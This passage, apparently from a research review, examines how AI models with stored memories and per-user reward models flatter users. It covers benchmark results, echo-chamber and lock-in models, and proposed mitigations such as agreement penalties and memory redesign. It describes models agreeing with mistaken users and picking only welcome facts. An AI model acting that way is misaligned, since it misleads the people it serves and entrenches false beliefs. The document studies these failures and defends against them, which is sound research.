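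Even so, memory profiles had a larger effect than the original conversations for three of Jain and colleagues' five models. A matched profile also had a larger effect than a personal conversation in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, and extracted memories had a larger effect than full conversations in MIST. A likely reason is that a profile states what a conversation only implies and leaves out most of the doubts and objections. For example, a student may spend an hour discussing whether to abandon her thesis and hear several reasons against it, but the assistant may store only "wants to leave graduate school" and start from that memory the next time she asks for advice.

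Llama 4 Scout is an exception, since it became more sycophantic with conversations but not with profiles. Jain and colleagues suggest it may be bad at writing profiles, in which case its profiles would have contained little for it to follow. PRISK may understate the effect of ordinary memories, because a real assistant can retrieve old conversations that do bear on the answer.

### How often real users would notice the effect

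PersistBench tests sycophancy by putting between 4 and 16 memories in the system prompt and then asking a question that calls for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of these tests. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5%. Questions that invited the model to confirm the user's view of themselves had the highest average failure rate, 94.9%.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions and memories that would produce these failures. A language model generated variations, other models answered them, and the search favored the variations that led to the worst replies. The researchers then tested the candidates on other models and had people check that the candidates were realistic. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

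The scoring also raises the failure rates, because a model fails a test if any of its three replies is bad. GPT-5.2's failure rate of 59% could mean that each reply had only a 26% chance of being bad, since 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.59. It could also mean that all three replies were bad on the same 59% of tests. Its failure rate per reply is therefore between 26% and 59%. For the median model, the range is about 72% to 98%, which is still very high for questions that people judged realistic.

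Turning memories off substantially reduced the sycophancy failures, so the memories caused many of them. Pulipaka and colleagues also swapped memories between test cases, which cut failures involving irrelevant personal remarks by a factor of 2 to 12, but they did not use this control on the sycophancy tests. Doing so would show how much of the flattery was tailored to the user.

Apart from the 38 students in Jain and colleagues' study, most of the people in these experiments were synthetic. A synthetic profile can be clearer and more consistent than the memories a real assistant collects, which may be sparse, contradictory or mostly irrelevant, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often users encounter the problem. Real records could also have a stronger effect, because someone who has used an assistant for years leaves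 far more information than the students did in two weeks.

Most of the studies also rely on language models as judges. In Jain and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of replies. Random errors usually make a difference between conditions look smaller than it is. It would be more serious if a judge scored a warm, personal tone as agreement, because memories could change a reply's tone without changing its assessment. MIST avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, and it still found a large effect on moral questions.

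In 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. These experiments provide such evidence for a range of models, but not for ChatGPT as its users experience it. Jain and colleagues built a simpler version of commercial assistants' memory features because the real ones are not available through the interfaces that researchers use. Bensal and colleagues tested commercial memory systems that companies add to their own applications, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

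Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since replaced many of them. Newer models did better on some tests. A matched profile affected Claude Opus 4.6 far less than GPT-4o Mini, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in PersistBench. But when GPT-5.2 used Mem0, it followed the user's mistaken moral view in 41.2% of eligible cases. A model that handles one kind of memory well can therefore still fail with another, so it is risky to assume that the next version will be safe because the last one improved on a single benchmark.

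### Adding ratings to the record

The records in these experiments contain facts, beliefs, preferences and old conversations, but no thumbs ratings or choices between replies. The experiments show that a model may agree with people because of who they are or what they have said, but not what it would do if it could also see which replies those people had rated highly or chosen.

Williams and colleagues' model treated users differently according to their stored memories, but only after training on feedback from simulated users. An assistant without this training might ignore a list of ratings, as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to do with Barreto and colleagues' ten comparisons.

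Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving an assistant the same profile of a novelist with one of two rating histories. In one, she approved of praise and rejected criticism, and in the other she did the reverse. They would then ask the assistant about the same weak chapter in each case. Because the profile, the question and the number of ratings would be identical, any difference in unwarranted praise would have to come from what she had approved of.

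## Whether tailored agreement creates an echo chamber

An assistant can tailor its agreement to a user's profile or ratings without changing her opinions. The argument's fourth premise is that, without correction, those opinions will narrow until she is in an echo chamber, where she mostly encounters her own views.

A single flattering reply doesn't create an echo chamber, because the user may still hear the opposite from a colleague. An echo chamber also differs from a filter bubble, in which an algorithm selects what a person sees. That selection may have nothing to do with opinions, as when a cyclist's feed fills up with bicycles. People can build an echo chamber without an algorithm by choosing friends who agree with them.

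Batista and Griffiths (2026) observe in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a search engine selects from existing content, while a language model generates content on demand. The model can therefore argue for a view that nobody has defended before.

### How a view could feed on itself

Suppose a father is fairly sure that sugar makes his children hyperactive, a belief that controlled trials have not supported. When he asks his assistant about a birthday party, he gives a thumbs down to a reply that mentions the trials and a thumbs up to one that sympathizes and suggests fruit instead of cake. If the assistant uses a personal reward model, replies that agree with him now score a little higher. The next time he mentions sugar, the assistant agrees, and he becomes more sure of his belief. He then likes contradiction even less and rates the next reply accordingly.

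Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe such a loop as a coupled dynamical system, meaning two systems that each take the other's output as input. Leaving out chance influences, the father's case looks like this:

next view = f(current view, reply)

rating = g(current view, reply)

next estimate of his taste = h(current estimate, rating)

next reply = k(next estimate, next question)

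Whether there is a loop depends on the first line. If the reply has no effect on his view, the assistant is only learning a fixed taste, and it could flatter him for years without making him any surer about sugar. Dean and colleagues complain that designers of recommender systems usually treat people's preferences as fixed. The personal reward models described earlier rely on the same assumption when they fit one set of weights to each user.

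### How agreement passes for evidence

Say the father is 70% sure of the claim, which is odds of 7 to 3. He thinks the assistant is twice as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false, so each conversation in which it agrees doubles his odds. After five such conversations his odds are (7/3) × 2⁵, or about 75 to 1, and he is 98.7% sure.

If the assistant would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be 70% sure. An intermediate case is an assistant that agrees with 90% of his true claims and 80% of his false ones. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

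| Agreeing conversations | He treats each as 2-to-1 evidence | Each is really worth 1.125 to 1 | The assistant always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 72.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 70% |

Even 80.8% is too high if the assistant agreed all five times because of one stored memory. The last four conversations would then have given him no new evidence, and he should have stopped at 72.4%.

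Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about a person who reasons correctly but misjudges where her evidence comes from. She states a hypothesis, and the AI gives her examples drawn from that hypothesis, which she takes for independent evidence about the world. Across many such people, the average belief stays where the original evidence put it, but each person becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis she stated. If 70 of 100 parents begin by blaming sugar and 30 by thinking it isn't to blame, the group ends with about 70 who are certain that sugar is to blame and 30 who are certain that it isn't. This happens even if none of them is vain or wants a particular answer.

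Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A chatbot showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule in this version was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence.

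When the sequences came from a fixed random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were statistically equivalent with a chatbot told to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess (8.4% and a rise of 9.5 points). Participants did no worse with a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences (11.8% found the rule). The harm seems to have come more from the choice of examples than from the compliments.

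The puzzle took about five minutes, and its outcome had no consequences. The father has watched years of birthday parties, so his belief may be harder to shift in either direction. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the result holds for deep-seated beliefs.

### A hundred rounds with a flattering source

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates much longer exchanges. A simulated person starts out undecided about a claim that is true. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief, and the chatbot reports one of two relevant facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When replying impartially, the chatbot picks one of the facts at random, while in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated,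 and may invent it.

The simulated user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she treats each reply as 1.5-to-1 evidence. Twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones make her 99% sure of the falsehood, a level of confidence that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Half of the simulated users reached it when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

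Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because it could still choose which true facts to share. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false view. If the chatbot can pick the more welcome of two facts for a person who has stated that view, she will hear one that supports it unless both point the other way. That happens 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time, so most of the facts she hears support her mistake even though most facts support the truth. This weakens the safeguard that Barreto and colleagues proposed, which uses a personal reward to choose only among accurate replies.

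Chandra and colleagues also simulated people who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. From about 60%, they became less common again because the pattern was easy to spot. By the same logic, an assistant that flattered a user on only a few subjects they cared about might be harder to catch than one that flattered them about everything.

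The simulated person has no other source of information, so the model assumes that nobody corrects the user, which is the first half of the fourth premise. It shows that the second half follows from the first.

### What people think after talking to a chatbot

Results from experiments with people are more mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation caused people's enjoyment. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which is the error the father makes when he counts agreement as evidence. The change in certainty is also consistent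 with Cheng and colleagues' finding that endorsement made people surer they were right in personal conflicts.

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In their own experiment, 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or which public policy to support. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

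The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. But its advice moved people away from their leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The shift was significant in ten tasks, and there was a significant shift the other way in one. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, but in tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

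People moved away from their leanings less after chatting with the more sycophantic AI, which favored supporting arguments by 59 points, but they did not end up further apart than with no chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so a typical person's ratings would not have pushed the system towards it.

These results and those from the number puzzle can both be right. In the puzzle, the chatbot could only give examples, and it gave ones that fitted the guess. In the decision tasks, it agreed with participants but also raised considerations they had overlooked. Whether agreement hardens a view may therefore depend on what else the reply contains. A personal reward could harden a user's views even if it never made the tone more flattering, because a user who disliked counterarguments could train the assistant to leave them out. Conlon and Schwardmann did not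 test an assistant that had learned from a user's ratings, and most of the decisions they studied did not involve positions that people had spent years defending.

The wording of a question can also steer people towards their own views, and they often choose that wording themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky on how people search the web. Someone wondering about caffeine will often search for its health risks, or for its benefits, instead of its effects, without noticing the slant. Chatbots may add to the problem. Qiu, He and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Sharma and colleagues on search tools built on language models as evidence that opinions become less diverse. An assistant with memory might give a slanted answer even to a neutral question, since its memories could already indicate which answer the user expects.

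Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such effects in a three-week trial of 1,364 people. Those with the flattering assistant became no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and their certainty didn't rise as the conversations went on. But their preference for asking close friends and family for advice, rather than the assistant, was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with a flattering assistant were more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. People who feel that way may not raise the problem with a friend who might disagree with them.

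Personalized conversation can also correct people. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested AI dialogues aimed at each person's misconception. Ten days later, belief in the misconception was 12.2 points lower with these dialogues than with a textbook, and 29.1 points lower than with a neutral AI dialogue. Knowing what the father thinks about sugar would help an assistant change his mind as well as flatter him.

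### One large chamber or many small ones

A model that learns from everyone could also put everyone in the same echo chamber. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Lock-in occurs when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

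In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements, and the users also hear the assistant's estimate, which draws on theirs. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Users don't realize that the assistant has learned from them, so they count their own opinions twice. Their beliefs are certain to miss the truth in the long run if

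(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it otherwise. With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing the models would replace one shared echo chamber with a small one for each user, because lock-in can occur with any number of people. That is true in their model, but lock-in is harder to reach with one user. It requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, so either the user or the assistant must trust the other more than itself. If both weights are 0.5, a quarter of the user's confidence comes back to him on the first trip around the loop and a sixteenth on the second. In total, he overcounts his own evidence by about a third, and new measurements can still correct his errors. If λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, each trip returns more confidence than he put in, and his early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them.

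A flattering assistant could easily cross that threshold. If it gives the user's opinion four times the weight of its own evidence, the user only has to give the assistant's opinion a little over a quarter of the weight he gives his own. Personalization would protect people from a shared echo chamber only if the assistant stayed partly independent of the user it was learning from.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that was secretly summarizing their own opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. Since the same small language model played both the people and the authority, the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

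Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, to measure how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

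Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because other events could have coincided with the updates. It is also indirect, since people can write about fewer moral topics without changing their opinions on any of them. And a measure of variety across all users could miss personal echo chambers, because the combined messages could stay as varied as before even if each assistant only repeated its own user's views.

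### What a pooled model does to minorities

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) analyzes a single AI that collects a population's beliefs and feeds them back to it. People reach a consensus, but the feedback can distort it by changing how much each person's original information counts. This is a particular problem for people whose views the consensus leaves out.

The best argument for personal reward models is that they could serve users with minority views better than a pooled model does. Suppose 90 of 100 users hold one view about how to care for an aging parent and 10 hold another, for religious reasons. A pooled reward model will tend to favor replies that suit the 90, and the other 10 will keep receiving advice based on values they don't share. Some minorities also want more correction than the average user, like the 30 users in 100 who preferred criticism of the business plan.

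But giving a minority view to the people who already hold it doesn't bring it to anyone else. Under the pooled model, all 100 people hear the majority's view about aging parents, including the 10 who disagree with it. If the personal models simply echo their users, those 10 hear their own view instead, and no one hears disagreement. The 90 don't hear the minority's case under either system. To represent a minority fairly, an assistant would have to explain the minority's view well to people who don't share it, and a reward based on each user's own approval does little to encourage that.

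### Why the chamber may not close

Recommender systems have personalized what people see for much longer than chatbots have, so they are the nearest precedent. Qiu and colleagues list randomized trials, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers in these systems, along with studies that found the opposite, and say that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. The precedent is also imperfect because recommended videos, unlike chatbots, don't reply to a viewer's objections.

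People have other sources, too. If the father, now 98.7% sure about sugar, asks a pediatrician whose opinion he treats as 20-to-1 evidence against the claim, his confidence falls to about 79%. A second such opinion would lower it to about 16%. He would be in an echo chamber only if he stopped asking other people or stopped believing them. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with the flattering assistant spent less time with others, though they were slightly less satisfied with those interactions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from an echo chamber.

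These are averages, and the premise concerns the minority who reward agreement. The most serious cases involve very few people. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots led people to become very confident in outlandish beliefs. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports that psychiatric researchers blame an "amplification spiral" of sycophancy, mirrored language and highly personal replies. In an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% reported patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions. The danger deserves attention, but these reports have no comparison group, so they can't show how often chatbots cause delusions or how much personalization adds to the risk.

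### Whether anyone has observed the whole loop

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to testing this. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

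People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, and personalization made no difference to either trend. At first, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed to know them felt presumptuous. As the study went on, the messages of people whose chatbot had a memory contained more personal disclosures, which would give a real assistant more material for tailoring its replies.

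The effect on other sources of advice depended on the kind of personalization, so personalization as such didn't cut people off from human advice. After five days, people with the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop for friends or experts, although their difference from the ordinary group was statistically clear only for experts.

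The trial tested only part of the feedback loop. Its chatbots did not learn from anyone's ratings, and its reported outcomes covered closeness, reliance, disclosure and advice, but not whether people's opinions hardened. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer, but their assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also leaves open whether repeated exposure to consistent AI replies gradually changes what people believe.

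We found no study that follows real users through the whole loop, in which an assistant learns from their ratings, adapts its replies to them and changes their views enough to alter their later ratings. The fourth premise therefore rests on evidence about separate links in the loop, and the experiments disagree most about whether agreement makes beliefs firmer. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are in the best position to run a long randomized trial, because they have the users and the records. They suggest that researchers outside those companies use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before the user sees them.

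## How to personalize without flattering

Developers can weaken one part of the feedback loop before anyone has studied the whole loop. Safeguards can apply to the ratings a system collects, the reward it learns from them, the memories it puts in the prompt, or the checks that testers and users make afterwards. Better evidence can prevent flattery that comes from misreading a user, but a system that reads a user accurately can still flatter them, and preventing that requires limiting how the system uses what it has learned.

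### Collecting better ratings and trusting them less

Conflict pairs show whether a user prefers agreement, but they rarely arise by chance. A developer could create them by having the assistant write an honest reply and a more agreeable but worse one, then asking the user to choose. Ten of these comparisons would provide as many conflict pairs as about 77 ordinary comparisons.

Testing users with pairs of equal quality, in which one reply is more agreeable, would be kinder but less informative. In the earlier model, a quality seeker picks the agreeable reply in such a pair half the time, while an agreement seeker picks it 88% of the time. Each agreeable choice therefore multiplies the odds that the user is an agreement seeker by about 1.8, compared with 7.4 for a conflict pair, so three or four of these choices provide about as much evidence as one from a conflict pair.

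In a staged conflict pair, the assistant offers bad advice on purpose, and some users will take it. Restricting the pairs to poems and party menus would limit the harm, but how much a user likes praise for her poems may not predict how much she likes agreement about money. Asking users separately which reply was more useful and which was more pleasant might not help either, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated endorsing replies higher in quality.

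A developer can also hold a new user's estimated taste close to the population's until evidence accumulates:

estimate = [n / (n + c)] × user's own estimate + [c / (n + c)] × population average

Here n is the number of informative choices the user has made, and c sets how cautious the system is. If c is 10, two choices give the user's own estimate a weight of only one-sixth.

For the user who picked the agreeable reply in both of her conflict pairs, a system that fitted only those two choices might produce weights of (0, 2), meaning that she cares only about agreement and not about quality. Blending those weights with the population average of (1.8, 0.2) gives (1.5, 0.5). With the blended weights, the honest reply in her next conflict pair scores one point higher than the flattering reply, instead of two points lower. She would have to pick the agreeable reply in nine conflict pairs, without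 exception, before the flattering reply scored higher. About 13 of the 900 quality seekers picked the agreeable reply twice by chance, but almost none would pick it nine times.

The earlier calculation, which put the chance that she seeks agreement at 86%, also started from the population, but it gave each click full weight. The blend is more cautious, which makes sense if both clicks may have come from one bad evening.

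This caution slows all learning, so even a user who only wants shorter answers would have to wait. The developer could set a small c for length and a large c for agreement, but a reward-feature model learns unlabeled features, and one feature may mix length and agreement. The population average must also be free of any bias towards agreement.

Staged pairs and blending both reduce flattery of users mistaken for agreement seekers, but neither prevents flattery of users who do reward agreement. Staged pairs identify those users more reliably, and blending only delays the flattery.

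### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a limit that acts on the reward. Training must not make a model agree with mistaken users more often than it did before. Many policies meet this condition, including the untrained one, so they look for the policy that meets it while differing least from what ordinary training would produce. They measure the difference by KL divergence, the average over the new policy's replies of

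log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) )

where π is the new policy and π* is the ordinarily trained one. The divergence is zero if the two are identical.

The solution is to train as usual with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ g(x, y)

As before, g is 1 if the reply agrees with a user who is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A single deduction is enough because the condition depends only on the total probability of agreeing replies. Changing the proportions among the agreeing replies, or among the others, would move the policy further from π* without helping to meet the condition. The closest policy therefore reduces the probability of every agreeing reply by the same factor. Subtracting λ from the rewards of these replies achieves this by multiplying each one's weight by e^(−kλ), where k is the optimization strength.

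To find λ, recall that p is the base policy's rate of wrong agreement, and that m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) over its agreeing and other replies. With the penalty, the rate after training is

p m₁ e^(−kλ) / [ p m₁ e^(−kλ) + (1 − p) m₀ ]

This equals p when m₁ e^(−kλ) = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/k) ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase wrong agreement anyway, and λ is zero.

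In the earlier example, training at a strength of 1 raised wrong agreement from 30% to 76%. The formula gives a penalty of ln(7.39), or 2, which returns the rate to 30%. The rate doesn't fall further because the condition only rules out an increase.

The penalty also limits how often the model flatters, but not how lavishly. In the earlier example, where one compliment scored far above every other reply, a penalty of about 1.76 keeps wrong agreement at 30% at a strength of 1. But that compliment goes from 10% of the flattering replies before training to 94% afterwards. To prevent this, a developer would need a detector that measures the degree of flattery and a penalty that rises with it.

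Shapira and colleagues' analysis of the penalty is theoretical. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several replies. Shapira and colleagues do not establish how much usefulness their minimal penalty would preserve compared with a cruder one.

Any version must reliably detect when the user is wrong and the reply agrees with her. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply a view without stating it, that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's errors. False alarms also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right. Suppose a user is right, the model would agree with her 90% of the time, and its reward favors neither reply. If the detector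 treats her claim as false and applies a penalty of 2, the model will agree only 55% of the time.

### Setting the penalty for each user

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical at scale and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive one shared penalty that keeps wrong agreement steady on average. With personal rewards, that average can hold steady even as wrong agreement rises for the people who most need protection.

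In the earlier population, personal rewards made the assistant wrongly agree with agreement seekers much more often, but the average rate of wrong agreement across the population fell from 30% to 12.5%. The shared condition is therefore already met, so the shared penalty is zero.

The derivation works for any fixed reward, so a developer can put r(x, y, u) into it and calculate a penalty for each user.

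| Wrong agreement after training | No penalty | One shared penalty | Penalty for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement seekers | 76% | 76% | 30% |
| Other users | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8% |

The personal penalty depends on the reward the system has learned, whether or not that reward matches the user's preferences, so it limits both kinds of flattery. For the quality seeker who picked two agreeable replies by chance, the penalty also lowers the rate of wrong agreement from 64% back to 30%.

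Agreement seekers would still get more wrong agreement than anyone else, so some tailored flattery would remain. An agreement seeker would get it 30% of the time with her own record and about 8% of the time with a random person's, which makes T(u) 22 points. Raising her penalty from 2 to 4 would lower her rate to 5.5%, the same as other users', and T(u) to zero. The developer has to decide whether to judge her rate against the model's rate before training or against the rate other users get.

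Calculating these penalties requires no extra ratings. The developer can prepare a bank of questions from mistaken users, with agreeing and correcting replies to each, and score the replies with every user's reward. Under the reward-feature method, the system computes each reply's features once, then does only a few multiplications per user. However, using a single penalty per user assumes that her taste for agreement is the same on every subject.

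The formula also assumes RLHF. If the assistant instead picks the best of several finished replies, the rate of wrong agreement changes more abruptly as the penalty grows. If it picks from four replies for the agreement seeker in the example, a penalty of exactly 2 makes honest and wrongly agreeing replies tie, so she still gets wrong agreement 30% of the time. With a slightly larger penalty, any honest reply beats a wrongly agreeing one, so she gets wrong agreement only when all four replies wrongly agree, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

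### Letting only the style vary

Another way to limit a personal reward is to use it to score only style, and to score accuracy with a model shared by all users. If the assistant adds the two scores, a strong enough taste can still outweigh accuracy. Suppose an honest reply to the novelist scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0 for style, and a gushing one scores 0.4 and 3. The gushing reply wins, 3.4 to 0.9. The assistant can prevent this with a gate that discards every reply scoring below, say, 0.8 for accuracy, and then use the style score to choose among the rest.

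A gate works against both kinds of flattery only to the extent that the shared model can detect them. That model may itself be biased, since Fein and colleagues found sycophancy even in high-quality reward models. A bias shared by everyone would produce ordinary sycophancy, but the personal reward could still pick the most flattering reply that passed the gate.

The harder problem is that many choices of style change the substance:

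- **Length.** A man who likes two-line answers asks whether he can stop taking his antidepressants. Two lines have room for an answer but perhaps not for a warning about withdrawal.
- **Confidence.** Someone who dislikes hedging prefers "the lump is harmless" to "the lump is probably harmless". The missing word is the reason to see a doctor.
- **Order.** A reply can mention the fatal flaw in a plan after six compliments, where a hurried reader will miss it.

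Every sentence in such replies can be true, so an accuracy score may not detect the problem. Similarly, forbidding lies did not fully protect the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

A stricter gate could check for omissions. Before the system looks at the user's record, the shared model would list the points that any adequate reply must include, such as the staff costs missing from a business plan. The assistant would reject replies that left one out, and follow the user's preferences in wording the reply. The man who likes two-line answers would sometimes get four lines because the required points didn't fit in two. On matters of taste, such as whether a memoir is ready, people would disagree about what belongs on the list, so there would be few agreed points to check for. The experiments on personal rewards described earlier did not test whether either gate reduces sycophancy.

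### Fixing memory

Researchers have tested more safeguards for memory than for personal rewards. The table shows results from three of the benchmarks described earlier. The MIST figures are for moral questions with Mem0.

| Fix | Benchmark | Sycophancy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | MIST | 41.0% → 26.5% | Correct recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's messages too | MIST | 41.0% → 20.3% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
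| Replace memories with summaries of both sides | MIST | 41.0% → 12.8% | Correct recall 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Insert only memories very similar to the question | PersistBench | Failures 88% → 14% | Failures to use helpful memories 20% → 97% |
| Have a second model select the memories | PersistBench | Almost no change | Failures to use helpful memories 19% → 27% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | MemSyco-Bench | Accuracy when evidence and preference conflict up 31.6% with the full conversation | Personalized use of memory down 13% to 21% |

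The best results came from changing what the system saves. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with summaries of about the same length that recorded both sides of the conversation. This cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, to 12.8%, which was still about twice the rate with the full conversation. It also slightly improved recall of facts from long dialogues.

Bensal and colleagues don't recommend either of their two more successful fixes as it stands. One fix relabeled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them, but Mem0 then tended to record a misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The researchers suggest keeping both positions and recording who held each. The summaries used in the other fix had no way to update themselves, so contradictions would probably build up over months of use. The researchers tried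 these fixes only on Mem0, and their recall test doesn't show whether the assistant would still adapt well to someone's tastes.

Filtering memories by relevance forces a harsher tradeoff between reducing sycophancy and keeping useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how similar each memory was to the question and raised the minimum similarity from 0% to 60%. Sycophancy failures fell sharply, but the assistant failed almost every test that called for a helpful memory. When a language model chose the memories instead, it kept more of the useful ones but barely reduced sycophancy. This is probably because the memories that cause sycophancy are often relevant, like the mistaken belief about antibiotics and colds.

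Prompt instructions can allow some uses of a memory and discourage others, but a general warning about memory also discourages helpful uses. Xiang and colleagues found that such a warning helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose evidence over a user's preference, but slightly worsened average results across all five tasks with each of the three memory systems they report. Asking the model "Are you sure?" worsened results more, by an average of 9.9% to 27.7%. It seemed to reinforce answers that memory had already shaped.

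A more detailed instruction did better in PersistBench. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the memory instructions after seeing examples of failure. The resulting prompt told the assistant to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. Across five models, no other prompt they tried beat it on both sycophancy and the use of helpful memories. But the rewriting used examples from the benchmark, so the prompt may do worse on other questions.

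Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing retrieved memories, such as asking the model to criticize its use of each memory or condensing them into a shorter text. The more forceful methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered performance on a separate memory test by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved performance but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. With every method, the assistant still scored well below one without memory. These are overall scores, so they don't measure how much each method reduced flattery.

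The results suggest separating kinds of memory as well as kinds of question. For a factual question, a system could withhold the user's opinions and keep facts about her situation. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe needs the assistant to remember her allergy but not her faith in herbal remedies. Where opinions and facts are hard to separate, the assistant could first reach a verdict without the user's record, then use the record to decide how to explain it. The verdict could not depend on what the user likes to hear, although the explanation might soften it. The verdict would also leave out legitimate evidence, such as the fact that the person asking about a drug interaction is a pharmacist. None of the four studies tested this two-step design.

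Such limits apply whether a memory is true or false, so they can reduce both kinds of flattery. Correcting false memories would reduce only the flattery that comes from those mistakes.

### Testing with exchanged profiles

Before a release, a developer can test any of these safeguards by swapping users' records and calculating T(u) on a fixed set of weak plans, false claims and flawed drafts. Some of the records should come from people who reward agreement, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained looked harmless on benchmarks that didn't include such people.

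The developer should then report results for the worst-affected users as well as the average, because the average can hide them. One simple measure is the mean T(u) among the 5% of users with the highest values.

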